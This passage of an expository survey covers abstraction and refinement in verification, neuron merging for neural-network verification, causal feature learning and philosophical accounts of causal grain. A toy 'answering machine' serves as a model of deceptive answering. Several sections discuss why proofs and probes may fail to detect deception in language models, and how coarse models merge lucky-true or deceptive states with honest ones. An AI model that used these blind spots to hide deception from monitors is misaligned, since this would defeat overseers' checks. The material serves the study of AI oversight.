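A false alarm is useful because it identifies a merger that blocks the proof. *Counterexample-guided refinement* starts with a very coarse model and searches it for a run that violates the property. If there is no such run, the property holds for the real system. Otherwise, the program tries to reproduce the run in the real system. If it succeeds, it has found a real fault; otherwise it splits a cell and starts again.

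The program finds the cell to split by following the alarm through the real states until no real transition continues it. In one of Clarke and colleagues' examples, twelve states are grouped into four cells of three, and the coarse model has a run through all four cells. The real system can follow this run as far as state 9 in the third cell, but state 9 doesn't lead to the fourth. The coarse model has that last transition only because state 7, also in the third cell, leads to the fourth, and the real system never reaches state 7. Putting 7 and 9 in different cells removes the alarm.

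The third cell also contains state 8, which the system never reaches and which doesn't lead to the fourth cell, so it could be grouped with either of the cell's other two states. Such choices make it hard to keep the model small. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They use a fast method that always removes the alarm but may create more cells than necessary. The loop still ends because there are finitely many states and every round splits a cell.

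They tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two other leading verification programs had failed to verify. Their program simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. The method split cells only where an alarm required it, and didn't have to make the partition closed as partition refinement does. The final model was therefore suited to one property and might be useless for another.

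### Merging neurons instead of states

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies this loop to neural networks, grouping neurons rather than states. The property is an upper limit on the network's output. The smaller network must never give a lower output than the original, so if it stays below the limit, the original does too.

One of their examples has two neurons that contribute

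8R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂)

to the output, where R replaces negative numbers with zero and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are not negative. To merge the neurons, take the larger of the two incoming weights from each input and add the outgoing weights, which gives 12R(4x₁ − x₂). This is never less than the original sum. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the original can reach 40 and the merged version 48. The merged version therefore proves that the output never exceeds 50. For a limit of 45, however, it raises a false alarm at the input (1, 0), and the method has to split the neurons again.

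Taking the larger incoming weight is safe only if a higher value of the neuron raises the output. The method therefore first replaces each neuron with up to four copies, each of which affects the output in only one direction, and then merges only copies of the same type. For copies whose higher values lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weight, so the merged neuron's value is a lower bound on the values it replaces rather than an upper bound. The resulting network can be used to prove a property of the original network's output, but it need not explain how the original computes that output.

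Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, the verifier settled 58 of 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. The merged networks on which it settled those 58 queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310 (counting inputs and outputs), because the method starts by copying neurons. On 900 queries about whether small input changes could alter the network's advice, the verifier settled 805 with merging and 893 without it, although merging was usually much faster when it succeeded. Merging can therefore save a lot of time, but it can also prevent the verifier from finding a proof that it would have found otherwise.

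One round of splitting may not be enough to remove a false alarm. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on one input, while the merged network outputs 6 and a partly re-split version outputs 1. If the property requires a negative output, both smaller networks violate it on this input, even though the original satisfies it.

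More neurons can be merged if the proof only has to cover a small set of inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) merges neurons whose values stay close together for every input in a given set, such as all images that differ slightly from a particular one, and adds an interval that covers the error. The guarantee holds only for inputs in that set. On some networks for recognising handwritten digits, the method kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified every image tested. It also ran on networks with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, but it reduced an aircraft network only to 61% of its original size.

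Ladner and Althoff also describe an earlier method that merged neurons with similar values on a dataset. It could remove many neurons when it didn't have to provide formal error bounds, but 80% to 90% of the neurons remained when it did. Similar values on a sample are therefore weak evidence that neurons can be safely merged for every input.

Verification programs can contain bugs, so researchers want them to produce proofs that a separate program can check. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose producing two proofs, one that the smaller network has the property and another that it over-approximates the original. They call this work in progress and leave its evaluation for later.

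The leading tools now mostly simplify how values pass through the network instead of merging neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) draws this distinction. These tools typically keep all the neurons but calculate only bounds on their values, and they divide the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. This is still over-approximation followed by refinement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best performers in the competition worked this way. The winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, and the largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

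Progress is slower for recurrent networks. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tests networks with only 16 to 128 hidden neurons and finds that refinement gives stronger guarantees but always takes longer. By comparison, the largest language model in the belief-state experiments had about nine billion parameters, roughly 65 times as many as the competition's largest network.

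### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to verify. The competition's problems specify a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, for example that no small change to an image alters its classification. Its sentence-classification problem uses a network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for deception in a large language model. People disagree about what counts as deception, and even an agreed definition would have to be turned into a rule that decides whether any possible list of activations counts as deceptive. Writing such a rule was easy for the answering machine only because its design includes a variable, c, that determines the route.

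An incomplete set of labels still rules out many bad mergers. Of the 4,140 ways to partition the machine's eight states, 225 keep the output, and only 25 of those also keep whether the answer is false. The falsehood label therefore rules out eight-ninths of the partitions that the output alone would permit, even though it doesn't separate (1,1,0) from the honest states. Keeping the output and the wish label leaves 16 partitions, and keeping the output and both labels leaves four. Adding a label can only split cells, so an irrelevant label makes the model larger but doesn't remove any distinctions.

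Proxy labels are riskier when people use them for proofs. Suppose the label is the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to detect deception from activations. Refinement can ensure that the coarse model keeps the probe's distinctions, including its mistakes. A proof that no flagged state ever occurs then rules out deception only if the probe flags every deceptive state, though it may also flag some honest ones. Showing that the probe flags every deceptive state would require the definition of deception that it was supposed to replace.

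Another kind of proxy compares runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new format for writing properties, unlike the old one, is designed to cover several applications of one network. For the answering machine, one could require that changing only w never changes the output. This requirement fails in exactly the four states where the answer follows the listener's wishes, so it reproduces the wish label without mentioning c or the machine's motives. For a language model, one could require that the answer stay the same when only the listener's preference changes. This is easy to test on a particular pair of prompts, but a proof would also need a formal rule for which pairs differ only in that preference, and nobody has such a rule for ordinary language.

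## Merging states that have the same causal effects

Changing only the listener's preference to see whether the answer changes is an intervention. Another rule for merging states uses interventions and merges two states if setting the system to either one has the same effect. This rule comes from *causal feature learning*, a method for finding causes in raw measurements such as the pixels of an image. Unlike the rules based on prediction, it discards differences that accompany an effect without contributing to it. How many states it merges depends on the effect to be explained and the interventions allowed.

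### Seeing a state and setting it

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which features of an image cause a given behaviour in a person, animal or machine that sees it. Write T for the behaviour. Their *observational partition* puts images i and j in the same cell if

P(T | i) = P(T | j),

where P(T | i) is the probability of the behaviour when image i turns up on its own. Their *causal partition* puts the images in the same cell if

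P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(j)),

where do(i) means that an experimenter shows image i and changes nothing else.

The two kinds of probability can differ if a hidden factor h, called a confounder, influences both the image and the behaviour:

P(T | i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | do(i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h), with both sums over the values of h.

Seeing image i is evidence about h, so P(T | i) weights each value of h by P(h | i). P(T | do(i)) weights each value by its unconditional probability P(h), because an experimenter's choice to show the image is not evidence about h.

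In the running example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. One hidden coin determines whether there is a horizontal bar, and that bar makes the behaviour more likely. A second hidden coin determines whether there is a vertical bar. This coin also makes the behaviour more likely, but the vertical bar itself has no effect on the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour has a base probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.4, and heads on the second coin adds 0.3.

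| Bars in the image | Probability of the behaviour when the image turns up | Probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The observational partition has four cells and the causal partition has two, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. A vertical bar helps to predict the behaviour, but drawing one into an image does not change the behaviour.

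The answering machine can show the same pattern. Suppose every listener can check the answer, and nine times in ten the listener wants the answer that happens to be true. The listener's wish matches the machine's output 90% of the time, but changing the wish doesn't change the output. In a neural network, the input can be a confounder if the experimenter looks at only some of the neurons, because the input influences both those neurons and the rest of the network. If the state contains everything that later layers depend on, observing it and setting it lead to the same output.

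### Why one experiment per cell is usually enough

Finding the causal partition directly would take an experiment for every image, and there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Chalupka and colleagues reduce the work with their *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, which shows that for almost all models of this kind, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that it can merge observational cells but doesn't split any.

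A researcher can therefore work out the observational partition from existing records, run one experiment on each cell, and merge the cells that give the same result. In the bar example, this takes four experiments.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have *measure zero*, so someone who picked the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range would have no chance of hitting one. Chalupka and colleagues do construct some exceptions. The bar example becomes one if heads on the vertical-bar coin adds 0.4 instead of 0.3. The observed probability is then 0.5 both for images with only a horizontal bar and for images with only a vertical bar, so they share an observational cell. But setting the image gives 0.7 with the horizontal bar and 0.3 with the vertical one. A researcher who tested one image and assumed the whole cell had the same effect would be wrong about half the kinds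 of image in it.

The 2014 paper states the theorem for almost all models that produce a given observational partition, which seems too strong. If we require the tie in the bar example, so that the horizontal bar and the vertical-bar coin add the same amount, the two images have different effects unless that amount is zero. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) gives a later version that instead fixes the causal partition and a partition of the images by how likely each hidden factor is to produce them. A tie between images with different effects then requires an exact coincidence among the remaining probabilities.

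Near-ties are a bigger practical problem because they don't have measure zero. If the coin adds 0.39, the observed probabilities are 0.49 and 0.50, and telling them apart reliably would take roughly 40,000 observations of each kind of image. With less data, a researcher would probably merge two kinds of image with very different effects. Kinney and Watson (2020) add in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the theorem matters only to someone who accepts this way of measuring how common the exceptions are.

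### Testing the method on known causes

Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on simulated images with at most one bar of each kind and some random noise. They used the theorem to label the images by causal cell and trained a neural network with 100 hidden units to predict the labels. They then used the network to move images to the other causal cell with as little change as possible. In each round, the simulated subject responded to the changed images, and the researchers added the results to the training data.

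At first, almost 40% of the image changes failed to have the intended effect. After twenty rounds only 6% failed, and the program had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar while leaving the vertical one alone. The labels were causal from the start, so the early failures probably came from the network's errors on images unlike its training images. Knowing the right cells for naturally occurring images was not enough to predict what would happen to altered ones.

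The researchers could check these results because they had built the cause into the simulation. They couldn't do the same in their El Niño study because nobody had experimentally set the winds over the Pacific. The cells it found are therefore observational, and some of the distinctions between them may have no causal role. The study still shows that it can be useful to group states by their relation to another variable. When Chalupka and colleagues grouped the temperature maps by similarity alone, without the wind, El Niño did not appear as a group.

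### The choice of effect

A different simulation, in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, shows how the partition depends on the effect. Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar made some of the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a steady rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons did not respond to the images and fired in a rhythm of their own half the time.

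The algorithm recovered four causal cells of images from the images and responses: neither bar, horizontal only, vertical only and both. These cells form the coarsest partition that keeps all the information about the images' effects on the neurons. The algorithm correctly ignored the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons, which differed conspicuously between responses but did not depend on the images.

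If a researcher cares only about the pulse, two cells are enough, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. Sorting images by the vertical bar doesn't work, because adding a vertical bar has no definite effect on the pulse. The probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

### When a merged cause has no single effect

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) calls an intervention of this kind ambiguous. Its main example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. The example assumes that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one is high.

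| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Across the whole population, the probability of heart disease is about 0.48. If a doctor sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium by giving them high HDL and low LDL, the probability falls to 0.1. If the doctor does it with low HDL and high LDL, the probability rises to 0.8. Among people whose cholesterol is already medium, the probability is about 0.61, because nearly three-quarters of them have high LDL, so this figure correctly predicts their risk but not the result of either treatment.

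Spirtes and Scheines consider three answers a researcher could give when asked about the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium: the whole range of effects, an average over the ways to carry out the intervention with some prior probability for each, or "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines reject giving a single figure without a warning. Yet a randomised trial would produce such a figure, because its results would not reveal that another way of reaching the same cholesterol level has a different effect.

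The merger can also be harmless for one effect but not for another. In a variation on the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a heart disease probability of 0.3, so setting total cholesterol to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so the same intervention has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

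Spirtes and Scheines point out that standard methods for discovering causes assume that exact equalities like these two 0.3s don't happen by chance, but a merger is harmless only if such equalities hold. A useful exact macro-variable is therefore a kind of coincidence, unless something about how the system works explains the equalities.

The example has some historical basis. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that trials of diets meant to change total cholesterol gave conflicting results about heart disease. Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL may still be too coarse, because HDL may also combine particles with different effects. *Correction for Weak IV Bias and Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization* (2025) reports that trials that raised total HDL had inconsistent results, possibly because HDL particles differ in size and composition. In its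 genetic analysis, very large HDL particles had the strongest protective effect against atherosclerosis outside the heart and brain, and the evidence for medium and small ones was weaker.

The same problem arises in coarse models of neural networks. If several internal states count as "high confidence" but lead to different outputs, setting the network's confidence to high has no single effect, and an experiment that sets one of these states provides little evidence about the effects of the others.

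### Averaging over what the merger hides

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) allows ambiguous mergers and defines an intervention on the coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for.

In their example, insurance plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2. A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into a single category, "cheap". Plan 1 makes up 80% of the cheap plans that company A sells and 20% of those that company B sells. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company A and 0.26 at company B.

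The company now appears to affect approval even for customers with the same kind of plan. In the detailed model it has no such effect, because each plan has the same approval rate whichever company a customer buys it from. Xia and Bareinboim show how to add the missing connections to the coarse model so that its calculations are correct.

These averages are correct as long as the choice of plan follows the usual proportions. Someone who deliberately picks plan 2 for a customer gets a 10% approval rate from either company. The weakly lumpable models described earlier have the same weakness.

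### Letting goals decide which differences matter

Kinney and Watson object that the causal partition can merge both too little and too much. They illustrate this with a made-up table of smoking habits and age at death.

| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
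| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The brands have slightly different effects, so the causal partition keeps them separate, although hardly anyone deciding whether to smoke would care about the difference. Causal feature learning also partitions the effects, merging outcomes that are equally likely under every intervention. In this table, dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later have equal probabilities in every row, so it merges them, although few people would want a model to treat them as the same outcome.

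Their remedy is to add a *utility function*, which assigns a number to how much a person values each combination of habit and age at death. Two outcomes are merged only if the person values them equally whatever the habit. Two habits are merged if both have the highest expected utility or neither does. With the utilities in the paper, the expected utility is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. Neither kind of smoking has the highest expected utility, so the two are merged.

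This rule divides the options into the best and the rest, which is enough for someone who can choose freely. But if the person can't quit, the choice of brand matters under the same utilities, and the partition has discarded the distinction between brands. The partition can also put an option that is slightly worse than the best in the same cell as a disastrous one. This seems a serious drawback for safety work, where people often need to know how bad the alternatives are.

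Kinney and Watson applied the rule to the Pacific data for an imagined person who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C. The only wind pattern that stood out was the westerly one associated with El Niño. They consider the objection that such a method only reflects a person's interests and discovers nothing about the system. They reply that every discovery, including the discovery of which large-scale states matter, serves some goal.

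The reply is reasonable, but a partition can then be no better than the goals used to define it. Someone who only wants true answers from the answering machine would get one cell for true answers and one for false ones, which again groups (1,1,0) with the honest states.

### Approximate cells in social science data

Effects are also unlikely to be exactly equal in data about people. Huang and colleagues wanted to use causal feature learning on variables such as age, income and race, which are closely related and sometimes made up of one another. Many of these variables are continuous, so the researchers divide the outcome into ranges and merge people with the same chance of falling into each range. The Causal Coarsening Theorem still holds, but this method discards differences within a range.

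They also prove that approximate partitions always exist. Here, "approximate" means that any part making up more than a chosen share ε of a cell must have average effects within ε of the whole cell's average. This condition barely constrains smaller parts, so a few states with unusual effects could go unnoticed.

For example, suppose one in a hundred of the answering machine's listeners can't check, and the machine's own finding is equally likely to be yes or no. Setting the listener's wish to "yes" instead of "no" then raises the probability of a "yes" answer only from 0.495 to 0.505. A researcher who ignores differences below 0.02 would conclude that the wish has no effect worth keeping, even though it completely determines the answers to listeners who can't check.

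Huang and colleagues tried the method on data from a randomised job-training programme, with the change in participants' income as the outcome. Many participants under 20 ended up in the same cell whether or not they had received training, which suggests that training made little difference to them. This is consistent with a conventional regression, in which older participants gained significantly more from training.

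This conclusion requires random assignment. If young people with better earning prospects had been more likely to stay out of the programme, the same cells could have appeared even if training had helped everyone equally.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the liberal-leaning *Washington Post*, one to the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. The original study estimated that both papers moved readers slightly towards liberal views, but neither effect was statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the readers' individual characteristics with cells, they estimated that the *Times* moved readers towards conservative views instead. The effects are so uncertain that this change may well be noise, so the result is weak evidence that the cells kept the information that mattered.

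### The answering machine under different interventions

As before, the machine's state is (o, w, c), and it outputs o if c = 1 and w if c = 0. If an experimenter can only set the whole state at once and then read the output, the causal partition has two cells, the same as the partition by output. To learn more, the experimenter has to set the state and then change only part of it. Two states then belong in the same cell if they give the same output before any change and after every permitted change.

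| What the experimenter may change | Cells | States that remain merged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | All states with the same output |
| c, but only to 1 | 4 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,1); (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) |
| c, but only to 0 | 4 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,0); (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) |
| c, to either value | 6 | (0,0,0) and (0,0,1); (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) |
| o and w | 4 | States with the same route and output |
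| o, w and c | 8 | None |

Setting c to 1 reveals the two false answers, (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), as the second turn did earlier. Setting c to 0 makes the machine output the listener's wish. This reveals (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), the two states where the answer is true only because the listener can check. An experimenter who can do both learns o and w in every state. But when o and w are equal, changing c doesn't change the output, so the experimenter can't tell what c was. The lucky true answer in (1,1,0) therefore stays merged with the honest one in (1,1,1).

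Changing either o or w is enough to reveal the route and so separate those two states. This gives the same four cells as the earlier label "follows the listener's wishes", with (1,1,0) merged with the false answer in (0,1,0). Each set of interventions therefore separates some states that the other leaves merged, and an experimenter who allows both sets has to keep all eight states apart.

A rule based on whole variables can merge even less. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies systems whose states change with chance and an agent's actions. It groups states that differ only in features that don't cause any part of a stated effect. Each of the machine's three variables affects the output in some states, so this rule merges no states. If every listener could check, w would become irrelevant, and the rule would group the four possible states into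 two cells.

An experimenter can change any activation in a real network, and a model that had to predict the effects of every such change might be able to merge almost no states. Someone who wants a coarse model therefore has to choose which changes it must predict the effects of, such as a change in whether the listener can check.

Researchers also have to specify which actions count as making each change. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a researcher who believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B will leave A unchanged. When a colleague sets B and A changes too, the researcher replies that the colleague must have intervened on A as well. If only actions that leave A unchanged count as interventions on B, no experiment can refute the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this kind of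 circular definition, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every test.

"Set w to 0" has an exact meaning for the answering machine, but for a language model it means changing some activations that a researcher believes represent the listener's wish, which may affect other things too. If the output then contradicts the coarse model, the researcher could blame the intervention instead of the coarse model. The researcher can prevent this only by specifying beforehand which changes to the activations count as setting which variable, and then accepting the result.

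## Philosophical and numerical criteria for the right level of detail

Deciding beforehand which activations stand for the listener's wish means choosing a variable, and there are many ways to choose one. Philosophers of science face a more general version of this problem, because people can describe the cause of almost any event in more or less detail, and scientists often give less even when they could give more. Some philosophers have tried to work out when less detail is better, and some researchers have tried to score levels of description numerically. Both approaches depend on the effect, variables and interventions chosen beforehand.

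### Causes that are just specific enough

A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say she pecks because it is scarlet or because it is red. Stephen Yablo used this example in 1992 to introduce *proportionality*, the idea that a cause should contain enough to account for the effect and nothing more. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, the claim about scarlet is too specific because it leaves out that Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. Yablo thought the claim about red was at least preferable, and also made the stronger claim that the one about scarlet is false.

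Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this intuition into two conditions. F causes E if E would occur whenever F was present, and would not occur if F was absent. Red meets both conditions for Sophie. Scarlet fails the second, because a target that isn't scarlet might be crimson, and Sophie would still peck at it. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, however, red fails the first condition and scarlet meets both. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the system, so the coarser cause isn't always better.

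Applying the conditions requires deciding which situations count as close to the actual one. In David Lewis's standard theory, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is, so the first condition holds automatically whenever F and E both occurred. List and Menzies allow other situations to be equally close. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that this adds a free parameter they do not explain.

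With the same answering machine, the listener's wish may or may not count as a cause of the answer, depending on which situations count as close. In state (1,1,0), the finding and the wish are both "yes", and the listener can't check. If the close situations are those where the listener still can't check, the wish caused the answer, because a wish for "no" would have produced a "no". If situations where the listener can check count as equally close, the second condition fails and the wish doesn't count as a cause, because even with a wish for "no", the machine might have given its own finding, which is "yes".

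### Detail that makes no further difference

The philosopher James Woodward has developed a more permissive test, *conditional irrelevance*. Let X be a macro-variable, Y the detailed state and E the effect. Both X and Y may make a difference to E. But if changing Y makes no difference to E as long as X keeps its value, Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X. In symbols,

P(E | do(y)) = P(E | do(y′)) whenever y and y′ give the same value of X.

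Once we know whether the target is red, its exact shade is irrelevant to whether Sophie the pigeon pecks. Total cholesterol fails this test because the mix of LDL and HDL still affects heart disease when the total is fixed.

Causal feature learning merges states that satisfy the equation, but Woodward concludes from it only that people may leave the detail out, not that they must. An explanation that gives the target's exact shade and lists all the shades that lead to pecking is just as good as one that mentions only red. The coarse explanation therefore has to be shown only to be no worse than the detailed one, which is easier than showing that it is better.

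Complete irrelevance is probably uncommon. In Woodward's example, the pressure and temperature of a gas predict its large-scale behaviour for almost all arrangements of its molecules. He therefore allows weaker versions, in which a few exceptional details still matter or the irrelevance holds only over a limited range. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this idea with an account in which the higher-level facts make some lower-level details irrelevant while others still matter. These weaker versions are reasonable for gases, where the exceptions are extremely unlikely to occur, but less reassuring for a network, where someone might produce an exceptional state on purpose.

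Conditional irrelevance also depends on the choice of effect. If the effect is the answering machine's output and X is the partition by output, all differences within a cell are irrelevant by definition, so merging (1,1,0) with the honest state (1,1,1) passes Woodward's test. The same merger fails if the effect is the route. The test gives the correct result in both cases, but it doesn't determine which effect to choose.

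### How the rules permit strange variables

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't favour sensible macro-variables even when the effect is fixed. She criticises an earlier rule of Woodward's, which she reads as requiring a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. "Red or not red" matches "peck or not peck", but so does a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, since the pigeon Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. This variable is more detailed than red, and the rule gives no reason to reject it.

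The same trick works for any event that has a cause. One value of the cause is the exact circumstances that led to the event, and the other is some exact circumstances that would have prevented it. These two values always match one-to-one with whether the event happens, however finely the circumstances are described.

Requiring the variable to cover every circumstance that would produce or prevent the effect is an obvious repair, but it favors explanations that scientists don't give, as Franklin-Hall points out. The requirement does favor red over scarlet and cyan, which leave out crimson and green. But suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The variable "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" covers more than red does, so the requirement favors it over red. By the same reasoning, an ecologist who knows that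 a boom in foxes reduced the number of rabbits should instead cite a variable that lumps the foxes together with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes. Scientists presumably avoid such explanations because they give too little information about what happened.

She then considers adding *stability*, the extent to which a causal relationship survives changes in background conditions. This seems to help, because red leads to pecking only if there is light and the nerves from the eye are intact, and food does so only under other conditions. The lumped variable needs all of these conditions to hold, so it is less stable than red. But if someone writes all the conditions into the variable, as in "a red target with enough light and working nerves, or food with enough moving air to carry the smell", no background conditions are left to disrupt the relationship.

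The resulting variable has one value for all the complete circumstances in which Sophie would peck and another for all those in which she wouldn't. It is proportional, covers every possibility and is as stable as a law of physics, but it contains no information about why she pecked this time. It is a causal version of Jenner's black box, which sorts states by the output they will eventually produce. For the answering machine, the corresponding variable is "the listener can check and the finding is yes, or the listener can't check and wants a yes", which groups states exactly as the output does.

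### Replies to the objection

Woodward accepts the objection about scarlet and cyan. His revised rule compares explanations by how fully they show what the effect depends on, and no longer requires a one-to-one match. The scarlet-cyan variable ranks low under this rule because it omits Sophie's response to every other colour.

He objects that the lumped variable combines things that can vary independently. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever the colour of the target, and a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not that of the tickling. A model needs separate variables for colour and tickling to predict what the blindfold would do. He also compares only explanations that people can actually write down, which excludes imaginary ones that list every molecule.

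This reply supports keeping the answering machine's two routes separate, since the finding and the wish can vary independently and a fault could affect only one of them. But the reply is in tension with conditional irrelevance, which allows the output cells to replace both variables when the output is the effect. The difference arises because the blindfold changes how the system works as well as its state, and a model needs to keep the routes separate to predict the result of such a change. Someone who never asks about faults or blocked pathways doesn't have this reason to separate them.

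In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) also defends the interventionist account against Franklin-Hall, arguing that moderately abstract explanations have the right balance of specificity and generality.

Franklin-Hall thinks the choice of variables needs a further limit. This limit could be metaphysical, such as a requirement that variables correspond to natural properties of the world. But if philosophers identify natural properties by looking at which ones scientists use, the requirement only repeats scientific practice. The limit could instead be pragmatic, based on human interests or abilities. Her main example is John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can control. We can change what someone does much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which is a reason to explain behaviour in psychological terms. The proposal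 gives less guidance for an artificial network, because an experimenter can set every neuron directly.

On David Kinney's pragmatist view, a distinction is worth including if it has value for someone who has to make a decision. The utility-based partitions of Kinney and Watson are based on the same idea. Woodward, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, credits Kinney and Tania Lombrozo with bringing out the connection between proportionality and the choice of grain, or level of detail.

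Suppose someone relies on the answering machine's outputs without knowing whether the original listener could check them. If all eight states are equally likely, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, trusting every output scores 0.75 on average, because the output is true in six of the eight states. Learning which route produced the output doesn't improve this score, because an answer that follows the listener's wish is still right half the time, so rejecting it is no better than trusting it.

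Now suppose the person can also pay 0.2 to consult an expert who is always right. Someone who doesn't know the route does best by consulting the expert every time, which is worth 0.8. Someone who knows it can trust the answers that come from the machine's finding and consult the expert only about the rest, which is worth 0.9. The distinction between routes is worth 0.1 if the expert is available and nothing otherwise. This is a clear way to decide what to keep, but the decision can become wrong when people get new options. A coarse model built before the expert was available would have had no reason to record the route.

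### Green, grue and the choice of variables

People who agree on the effect and on their goals can still divide up a system differently. *Counterfactuals and Grue* summarises the best-known illustration, a puzzle about emeralds. Every observed emerald is green, but it is also *grue*, meaning either green and observed or blue and unobserved. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet we expect unobserved emeralds to be green. One popular response is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue.

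A ban on variables like grue would rule out accurate descriptions of some systems. Describing the answering machine accurately, for example, requires a variable that switches between the finding and the wish depending on whether the listener can check.

Frederick Eberhardt, one of the developers of causal feature learning, applies the puzzle to causal models in *Green and grue causal variables*. The paper starts from a result by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends this to linear models in general and asks whether the ability to intervene or a preference for simple systems can help choose between the sets.

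Whether a description contains a causal arrow between its variables can depend on which variables are chosen. Suppose Y is always X plus some independent noise, so X causes Y. If B is defined as Y − X, the pair (X, B) contains the same information as (X, Y), because Y = X + B, but X has no effect on B.

An experiment doesn't by itself settle which set of variables to use, because interventions that look natural in one set can look contrived in the other. The first description uses X and Y, and the second uses X and B, where B = Y − X. Setting Y to 5 without changing X is a simple intervention in the first description, but in the second it means setting B to 5 − X, which makes B depend on X. Similarly, setting B to 3 is simple in the second description, but in the first it means setting Y to X + 3.

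Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that is closer to a neural network. A circuit takes four binary inputs and checks whether two pairs show the same relation. B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a second circuit, D₁ also records whether the first two inputs match, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

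The circuits always give the same output, and there is an exact translation between them, in which B₁ is D₁ and B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But B₁ affects the output and D₁ does not. To imitate setting B₁ to 1 in the second circuit, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 1 and rewire D₂ to compare only the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether we would say the second circuit carries out the first one's algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and without limits on these, claims about what a network computes can become far too easy to satisfy.

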